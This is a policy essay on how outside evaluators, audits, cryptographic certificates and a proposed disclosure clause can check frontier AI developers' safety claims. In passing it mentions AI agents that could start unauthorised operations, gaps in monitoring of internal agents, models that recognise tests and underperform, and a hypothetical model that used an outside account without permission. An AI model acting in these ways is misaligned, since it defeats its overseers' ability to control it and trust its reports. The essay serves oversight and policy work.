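METR had been checking Anthropic's confidential documents for some time before it began working inside the company. In March 2026, it reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR read the unredacted version, discussed the redactions, and found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly (METR, 2026).

METR's next review was less favourable, finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the danger of its models automating AI research was low (METR, 2026). Anthropic planned changes, which METR assessed in an updated review. METR had seen the redacted passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reader with only the public text could have suspected that the argument was weak, but could not have known whether the confidential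 material made up for the weakness.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started working in its offices with "employee-like" access. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR employees use company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require what it calls narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

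METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

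METR negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table works much like a Vaughn index, except that the verifier writes it and has no interest in understating the redactions. The state AI laws leave it to the developer to describe redactions.

The assessment also revealed that Anthropic's public and private statements differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the company's August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated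 that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was defensible because the company's best estimate was below two. But readers would reasonably have assumed a number further below two, and only someone with both the public and private versions could correct them. No redaction rule would have revealed the problem, because the company's summary hid how close its private estimate was to two.

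The same assessment shows a limit of verification. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. An outsider loses little by accepting a verifier's word for a date or a score, but would want to weigh ambiguous evidence too, since two experts who read the same private table might disagree. Anthropic's reason for the redactions also concerns competitors rather than attackers. That reason may be sound, because helping rivals go faster could increase the danger as well as cost Anthropic money, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can judge how much a rival would have learned.

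### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower arrangements on 16 November. OpenAI had already let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. It says the new assessors can also see some of its source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to the extracts in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

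Each organisation has its own task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and plans a second assessment of the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
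- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct training.

Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an assessment. The work could well make the models safer, but the public should not count it as a check on OpenAI's claims.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment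 and workspace.

OpenAI can see the Transluce report before publication and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. State law already leaves such models out of transparency reports, so the assessment will not fill the largest gap in what the public knows. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company to act but has no duty to tell anyone else.

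Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six staff for four months. Apollo plans two public reports and will state which questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable. That condition is worth putting into law, because a company could otherwise describe almost any bad result as confidential.

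Apollo's staff may also talk to OpenAI employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

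Requiring confirmation makes sense because one engineer may be wrong about what another team did. But an engineer might mention that OpenAI skipped a test. If OpenAI won't confirm this and no document proves it, Apollo could tell the public only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limited Apollo's conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal chat. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and hopes for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

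### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR still fails a reasonable test of independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants.

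The last point weakens the comparison with bank examiners the most. METR depends on being invited back, whereas a bank examiner works for the government and the bank cannot end the examination.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows how this dependence can affect a report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them hard to shut down. No company had the right to approve the whole report, but each could have withdrawn at any point before approving its own information for publication, and METR would not have told the public.

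METR noted redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a fairly high bar for disputing them. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships. Dropping a weak claim is ordinary editorial caution, but a regulator would have less reason to avoid saying which company performed worst.

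METR has also published findings that must have been unwelcome to developers. It publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report and published the figure of 1.97. In October, after tests with a researcher from Redwood Research, it reported several gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring to training runs it had not covered. METR's openness about its own compromises is another reason to trust it, but a less scrupulous verifier could accept the same terms without disclosing them.

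Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that verifiers test specific safety claims and publish whether each one holds. This would make it harder for a verifier to leave out awkward subjects. If a developer had to claim, for example, that its monitoring covered every training run, the verifier would have to answer yes, no or "we could not tell". The developer would still have reason to claim only what it could easily prove, so legislators would need to write the list of claims.

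### Audits under Illinois and California law

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The developer hires and pays the auditor. The public and the state both receive redacted copies of the report, so only the developer and the auditor have the full version.

This solves one of METR's problems, because a developer cannot refuse an audit or quietly withdraw from one that is going badly. But the developer can still choose a different auditor the next year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a motive to be lenient. Financial audits have the same weakness, and regulators respond by inspecting auditors' work. Illinois officials would find that hard without the full report. Legislators could also guarantee every auditor the right METR negotiated to say publicly whether redactions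 hid something that mattered.

California took a different approach in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems and models. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors and, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

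StateScoop describes the two laws as dealing mainly with who may verify a model, and less with what the public can read afterwards. If that is right, the contract between the developer and the verifier would usually settle who pays, what the verifier may see and who receives the full report, unless another statute does. The standards could still help with Gyges's objection. They might require an organisation whose staff shared offices with a developer's employees to disclose this or decline the job, and a reader could check whether an auditor was on the register.

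The California and Illinois laws would work better together. Illinois requires an audit, while California has begun to regulate the people who do them.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

Europe has the most experience with compulsory audits of technology companies. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The first reports came out in late 2024. Platforms choose their auditors, and several hired large accounting or consulting firms.

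The act's rules on independence are more specific than anything the AI companies have promised. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must agree not to sell them for the next 12. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. The platform must give it access to all relevant data and premises. A developer could already adopt these rules by contract, except for the duty to be audited.

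The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to report what it has done or explain why it disagrees. The platform must then publish the audit report and its response under the same deadline and redaction rule as its risk report. The Commission and the national regulator get the complete versions.

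In principle, this is the best arrangement described here, because a public authority can compare the two versions. But the public may gain little from it, since the Commission did not disclose its assessment of the cuts in X's risk report.

The quality of the audits is a separate problem. The act tells platforms to reduce "systemic risks" without giving a measure of success. Under the Commission's audit rules, each platform tells its auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The platform knows its service best, but a company that picks an easy benchmark can pass an honest audit. Goodman and Trehu's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), published by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, argued that audits without clear standards give false assurance and can make bad practices look acceptable.

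The overall opinion can also make a platform look worse than it is. Under the Commission's rules, one negative conclusion on a single duty makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform with a minor fault can receive the same overall opinion as one with a serious fault. To tell them apart, readers have to look at the conclusions on individual duties, which are only as useful as the explanations left after redaction.

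AI developers write their own frameworks and many of their own tests. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework will approve a weak framework as long as the company followed it.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Illinois audit | EU platform audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Developer | Platform |
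| Money and support | Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Developer pays | Platform pays |
| Can the company avoid it? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| What the public gets | Report with redactions, and a statement on whether they mattered | Same, but nothing on internal-only models | Redacted report | Redacted report and the platform's response |
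| Who else gets the full findings | Nobody by right | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Nobody by right | Commission and national regulator |

### Certificates that prove a score

Computers could do part of a verifier's job. Suppose a developer states that its model scored 0.58 on a virology test with 100 questions. The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret, and the evaluator who wrote the questions wants to keep those secret. They can produce a certificate that the score is genuine without showing either of them to anyone:

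1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, a short string of characters computed from the file. Changing anything in the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The evaluator publishes hashes of the questions and the scoring program.
2. Both send encrypted files to a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.
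3. The enclave decrypts the files, runs the test and calculates the score.
4. The chip signs a statement containing the three hashes and the number 0.58, using a secret key from its manufacturer.
5. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hashes with the published ones.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype along these lines in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had published. Their design also lets users check that the model answering them is the one that was tested, since a developer could otherwise certify a safe model and sell a different one.

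Running a model this way need not be much slower. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4% to 8% loss of speed on a widely used Nvidia chip. But all parties to an enclave still have to be online at the same time, according to Charnock and colleagues.

The more serious limit is physical security. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that someone with access to a server could read its memory traffic with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack extracted the secret keys that Intel chips use to sign such statements. On AMD chips it recovered keys belonging to software that ran inside the protected area, but not AMD's own signing key. The manufacturers do not promise protection against such attacks. In an AI evaluation, the developer may own the server and have a reason to cheat, so the test should run in a building that the developer does not control. The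 developer would then have to trust the building's operator with its model weights.

A zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else, avoids relying on the chip. Here the statement would be that some weights and questions match the published hashes and that running the scoring program on them gives 0.58. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

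The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. *zkPyTorch* (2025), by Xie, Lu and colleagues, reported that proving the output of an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took about 150 seconds per token, or piece of a word, on one processor core. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens for each of the 100 questions, the proof would take one core 174 days, or 1,000 cores about four hours. That is practical, but some tests have a model work as an agent on a long task, and these might produce ten million tokens, which would take 1,000 cores 17 days. If proving time rose in proportion to the model's size, a model a hundred times larger would take them almost five years. Charnock and colleagues likewise concluded in 2026 that tools of this kind must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

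A certificate also proves only that one run gave one score. Language models answer partly at random, so a developer that wants a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities could run it repeatedly and publish the lowest result. If the model had an independent 58% chance of getting each of the 100 questions right, the lowest score from 20 runs would average about 49%. The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the random choices in advance or requiring a certificate for every run.

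No certificate can prove that the test was good. The questions might be too easy, or have nothing to do with making a weapon. The developer might have trained the model on the answers, or tested it with poor tools and too little time, so it scored well below its real ability. The model might also have recognised the test and held back. The hashes would still match in all of these cases. And if the rules let the developer choose the test, it could get a valid certificate for whichever test makes its model look best.

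Experts have to judge these things, so certificates would be most useful alongside a human verifier. METR or a government institute could read the confidential questions, publish its opinion of them and record their hash. A certificate would then prove that the developer had used those questions and no others, without the verifier having to attend the run or hold the model's weights.

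## A disclosure clause tested against the known refusals

A verifier can vouch for text that stays secret, but the law must still specify which text can stay secret and who decides. Suppose a developer releases a hypothetical model, Heron, on 1 March with an eight-field evaluation report. The developer could publish each field immediately, publish it after a delay, or show it only to the regulator and a third-party verifier.

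### Sorting the eight fields

| Field | What Heron's report contains | Who sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks tested | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Public at release | Useless to a rival or an attacker |
| Thresholds | Lower biological threshold crossed, higher one not | Public at release | The release decision rests on it |
| Headline scores | 0.58 on a virology test of 100 questions, give or take 0.10 | Public at release | A rival can't build anything with it |
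| Test questions | All 100, with the model's answers | Regulator and verifier | Some could instruct an attacker, and publication would spoil the test |
| Safeguard weaknesses | A way around the biology filter, which the developer fixes on 20 April | Public after the fix | Dangerous only while it works |
| Training details | Data sources and methods | Regulator and verifier | A rival could copy them |
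| Evaluator | A nonprofit with 12 working days and no access to the model's internal workings | Public at release | Readers need it to judge the scores |
| Incidents | In February the model used an outside account without permission | Short notice at release, full account after a delay | The details may expose an open flaw |

Readers can use the number of questions to check the margin of error. If the questions are independent, a score of 0.58 on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 100), or about 0.05, and a 95% margin of error of about 0.10. With only 20 questions, the margin would be about 0.22.

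The questions can stay secret if the public learns enough about them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that transparency should apply mainly to a test's procedures and validity, not necessarily to questions still in use. It would make companies that rely on a test to show compliance disclose how difficult the questions are, who wrote the hardest ones and how those writers were paid, when the test last changed, and whether anyone checked that the model had not trained on it. Heron's developer could publish all of this, plus one redacted question. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns that redaction is not always possible or meaningful, though it is discussing program code. If blacking out the dangerous words leaves nothing readable, the developer should describe the question instead.

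Training details are the hardest field to sort. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs, who said that what the labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. One example is whether Heron trained on virology papers. The verifier could answer that question publicly without describing the rest of the training.

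*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends standard incident reports that avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that each contains a sufficient number of cases. This protects privacy when there are thousands of reports. But there are so few frontier developers that readers would learn almost nothing from categories this broad, and they usually need the narrative to understand the cause. Heron's developer should publish the narrative with staff names removed.

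### The clause in plain words

1. On the day it releases a frontier model, the developer publishes its evaluation report and gives the full text to the regulator and a verifier. A separate section applies the same duty to any model the developer has used internally for three months.
2. Nobody may withhold the following as a trade secret or as any other kind of commercial information: the risks tested; the thresholds and whether the model crossed them; overall scores and margins of error; the number of questions and runs; the model version and the safeguards active during testing; the evaluator's identity, pay, time and access; and the date and general nature of each incident.
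3. The developer must substantiate every other redaction, passage by passage, when it files the report. A claim without reasons fails. Commercial claims expire after a year. Security claims expire when the danger ends, or after six months if that is sooner. A different official may renew either kind on fresh evidence.
4. An independent regulator rules on each redaction within 20 working days and publishes its reasons, with the length of the passage and the ground for hiding it.
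5. Anyone may appeal within 14 days to a tribunal, which reads the full text, decides within 30 days and can order release. Disputed passages stay hidden until it rules.
6. Wherever text stays secret, the verifier publishes a statement of what it read, what it could not read, and whether the hidden text affects the report's conclusions. The developer may ask it to remove a secret, but not a finding.

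The list in part 2 has to be in the statute, because general wording gets weaker under pressure. California's training-data law, AB 2013, began as a duty to publish "a description". According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" after objections about trade secrets, feasibility and vague definitions. Lobbyists could oppose a list too, but they would have to argue in public for removing specific items, such as the number of test questions.

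Part 6 makes editorial independence for outside evaluators a right rather than a voluntary promise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

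The regulator in part 4 should also be independent of the government of the day. In the United States, a commissioner with a fixed term would be a better judge of redactions than the obvious candidate, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and the White House is itself fighting to keep a testing framework secret. CAISSI could serve as the commissioner's technical adviser.

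### Where the clause holds and where it needs repair

Heron's developer ran its own tests, so the government could not easily classify results that it neither produced nor controls. But if government testers had found the weakness in the biology filter, an agency could classify their finding. A judge would probably defer to the agency, as in *Larson v. Department of State*, which the agencies won. A developer could exploit this by leaving its most sensitive tests to the government. Legislators could prevent this by requiring the developer to run and publish its own test for every listed risk. Congress could also order agencies to publish the fields in part 2 as an unclassified summary, but a state could not, because it has no power over federal secrets.

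As drafted, the clause does not block secrecy claims based on other statutes. Part 2 rules out only commercial claims, so the developer might argue that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects a weakness it has reported to the government. The CIA won by relying on another secrecy statute in *CIA v. Sims*. The clause could be fixed by adding a sentence saying that the disclosure duty applies despite any other law, and that giving a document to an agency does not make the developer's own copy secret. Only Congress could give that sentence full effect, since federal secrecy statutes override state law.

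Customary confidentiality, the ground on which the newspaper lost *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, is much less of a threat because the developer has to publish the listed fields. But the regulator's copy of a withheld passage could remain exempt from records requests even after the developer's claim to withhold it expires. The regulator should therefore announce, as the American road safety agency does for crash reports, that it promises no confidentiality beyond what the clause allows. It should also post each withheld passage once the claim expires.

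A European legislature should say expressly that no general presumption covers evaluation reports, including when someone requests them under Regulation 1049/2001. Part 3 seems to rule out such a presumption by requiring a separate decision on each passage, but the European Commission applied one to the full version of X's risk report even though X also had a legal duty to publish the report.

A property claim over the listed fields would probably fail. Heron's developer knew the rules in advance, as Monsanto did from October 1978. The clause also leaves the training recipe secret, unlike the law that cigarette companies defeated in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*. The one-year limit on commercial claims is riskier. If the regulator refused to renew protection for a training method that rivals could still copy, the developer might win compensation. The statute should therefore guarantee renewal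 for as long as the developer can prove that rivals could still copy the method.

A free-speech challenge is a greater risk, mainly to the threshold field, because whether Heron crossed a threshold is partly a matter of judgment. Legislators could ask only what the developer decided, but X won *X Corp. v. Bonta* even though California had asked it to describe its own policies. The statute should state that the other fields remain in force if a court strikes down the threshold field, and that the duty for released models remains in force if a court strikes down the duty for internal models.

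The time limits add up to 72 days: 28 for the regulator (20 working days), 14 to appeal and 30 for the tribunal. The last dispute over Heron would end on 12 May. If the developer released a new top model every three months, as Anthropic did in 2025, that would be before Heron's successor arrived. But officials miss deadlines that carry no penalty, as the Commission usually does when it reviews refusals. If Heron's regulator missed its deadline, a commercial claim should fail automatically, but a security claim should go straight to the tribunal, because it would be reckless to publish a method of evading the filter over a missed deadline. However the clause is drafted, a developer could still ask a court to suspend the whole law.

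A developer can also leave out a result without refusing to disclose it, as OpenAI did when its system cards omitted the risk tiers. Under part 2, Heron's developer would have to fill in every field, even if only with "not tested".

### How published proposals compare

Many of these ideas come from the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), known as the Tshwane Principles. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres drafted them after consulting more than 500 experts from over 70 countries. The Principles are not binding, but they are stricter than most of the laws and rulings that AI requesters now face. Under the Principles, an official's certificate cannot settle whether disclosure would do harm, and a court should not ordinarily dismiss a challenge without examining the withheld information. Each secret also needs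 a date, condition or event on which its secrecy expires, and only a different decision-maker may extend that secrecy past the legal maximum.

Two of the principles fit AI especially well. The first bars a company from citing national security to withhold information unless a public authority responsible for security authorises or confirms the claim. California, New York and Illinois let developers make that claim without such approval. The second extends the right of access to information that authorities are legally entitled to obtain, even if they have not obtained it. Under that rule, a regulator with the power to demand Heron's report could not refuse a request for it by saying it had no copy.

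In other respects the principles suit AI less well. They cover security but not trade secrets, and they recommend a review at least every five years, which would come far too late for a model. They also allow secrecy for measures that protect critical infrastructure and only work if kept secret, an exemption that might cover a software flaw Heron had found in a power grid. But they set a very strong presumption that the public should receive any information that would help it understand or prevent a threat to public safety, including a threat from a private company.

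The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July. It would require developers to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything they redact, which California does not require. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier, who would send its report to the department and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not withhold it. If an official thought a redaction in the published version was too broad, the department would have 30 days to review it and could read the full text.

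The public could not ask for that review, and it would not apply to transparency reports. Developers could redact those reports to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", a ground that is not in the state laws and could cover almost every safeguard. The bill also drops the states' requirement that such redactions be "necessary". A developer that released a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could postpone its public report until a wider release, with no time limit, so a model used only by the White House's trusted partners might never get one.

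The bill exempts all verifiers' reports from FOIA. Since 2009, Congress has required such exemptions to cite a specific paragraph of FOIA. This one cites the whole act, so a requester could argue that it is invalid, though a judge might well think the intention clear enough to uphold the exemption.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) says the bill is meant to override state laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. The bill would probably also prevent a state from adopting the Heron clause. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both houses pass it before then.

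| Part of the clause | Tshwane Principles | FRONTIER Act | McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication duty | On public authorities | On developers, at release | Voluntary |
| Fields that can't be secret | A few, such as gross human rights violations | None | None, but 28 recommended items |
| Reasons and expiry | Both | Reasons only | Neither |
| Who decides on redactions | Public authority | Developer; department can review those in verifiers' reports | Developer |
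| Public appeal | Yes, to a body with full access | No | No |
| Statement on hidden text | No | Verifier must report limits on its own access | Yes, from an independent third party |

The reporting standard is the best source for the list in part 2. It also includes fields the clause lacks, such as how long staff had to interpret the results before release and what evidence would have changed their conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the standard with three developers' reports, partly to identify which items would be hard to supply. Legislators should run a similar trial before making any list compulsory.

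Other bills leave more to officials. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decide what developers must tell consumers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). An agency can update the list of required disclosures faster than Congress can, but it can also shorten it. A statute could prevent that by setting a minimum that the agency can only add to. In September, four senators from both parties proposed another transparency bill, which the FTC would enforce (Gold, 2026).

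Proposals on AI incidents mostly concern what companies tell officials. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests reporting deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest, legal protection for companies that report, and support for independent databases that could be used to check their reports. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) borrows from the rules for nuclear power, dangerous biological agents and aviation.

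Heron's incident might not qualify for any of these schemes, because it harmed nobody. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a dispute between those who would report only serious harm, as the EU does, and those who would report every incident and near miss, which would mean more work for companies and officials. For events during testing, a workable compromise would be to count any case in which a model acted outside its test environment or the testers had to stop it.

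### Objections to compulsory fields

Headline results could guide attackers. One score reveals little, but if every developer had to report in the same format, a would-be poisoner could rank the models and choose the most capable. The danger is greatest for a model whose weights anyone can download, since its developer cannot withdraw it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) replies that experience in computer security has shown obscurity to be a weak defense, and that coordinated disclosure of flaws makes systems safer. That is a good argument for publishing a filter's weaknesses after they are fixed, but a much weaker one for biology, where human vulnerabilities cannot be patched as software can.

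The clause leaves some room for this, because part 2 rules out commercial claims but not security ones. If the developer proved a real danger, the regulator could let it replace 0.58 with a range for six months while still publishing the threshold result. Greater secrecy might be justified for a discovery like the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December.

Some headline results could also help competitors. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to give Washington a closer look at AI's role in building new models. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on this subject because it might speed up rivals. An overall figure such as "roughly twice as fast" reveals the least, but part 2 would make even that public if the developer tested for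 this risk. The public would then have to accept some drawbacks.

A more serious objection is that developers may test or record less. If Heron's developer knows that a high score will be public, it can try fewer prompts, stop early or leave doubts out of the record. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, citing the Biological Weapons Convention as an example. It also points to EU aviation rules, which require reports but remove names and protect people from punishment. But the aviation evidence mainly supports protecting individuals, and removing names would not hide which company built Heron.

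Legislators can reduce the incentive by requiring a minimum set of tests and detailed records, and by letting the verifier repeat some of the tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Repeating tests matters even when they are compulsory, because companies can cheat. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which deliberately manipulated its emissions tests.

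A minimum set of tests requires agreement on what to test, and one objection is that regulators lack the skill to decide this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, writes that even cyber, chemical and biological capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. Under that framework, the government's testing centre would develop those methods later with the companies it measures. The institute adds that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that independent auditors have the same difficulty, because models change faster than the methods for evaluating them.

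However, judging a redaction is easier than judging a model, because the regulator does not have to decide whether Heron is safe, and part 2 already settles the simplest disputes. But a specialist still has to judge whether a paragraph about a pathogen would help an attacker, and specialists are expensive. A discussion draft from June, summarised by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would let the testing centre pay critical technical experts above the normal civil service scale. The tribunal would need its own experts too, because an official who cannot tell whether a paragraph is dangerous will probably approve the redaction.
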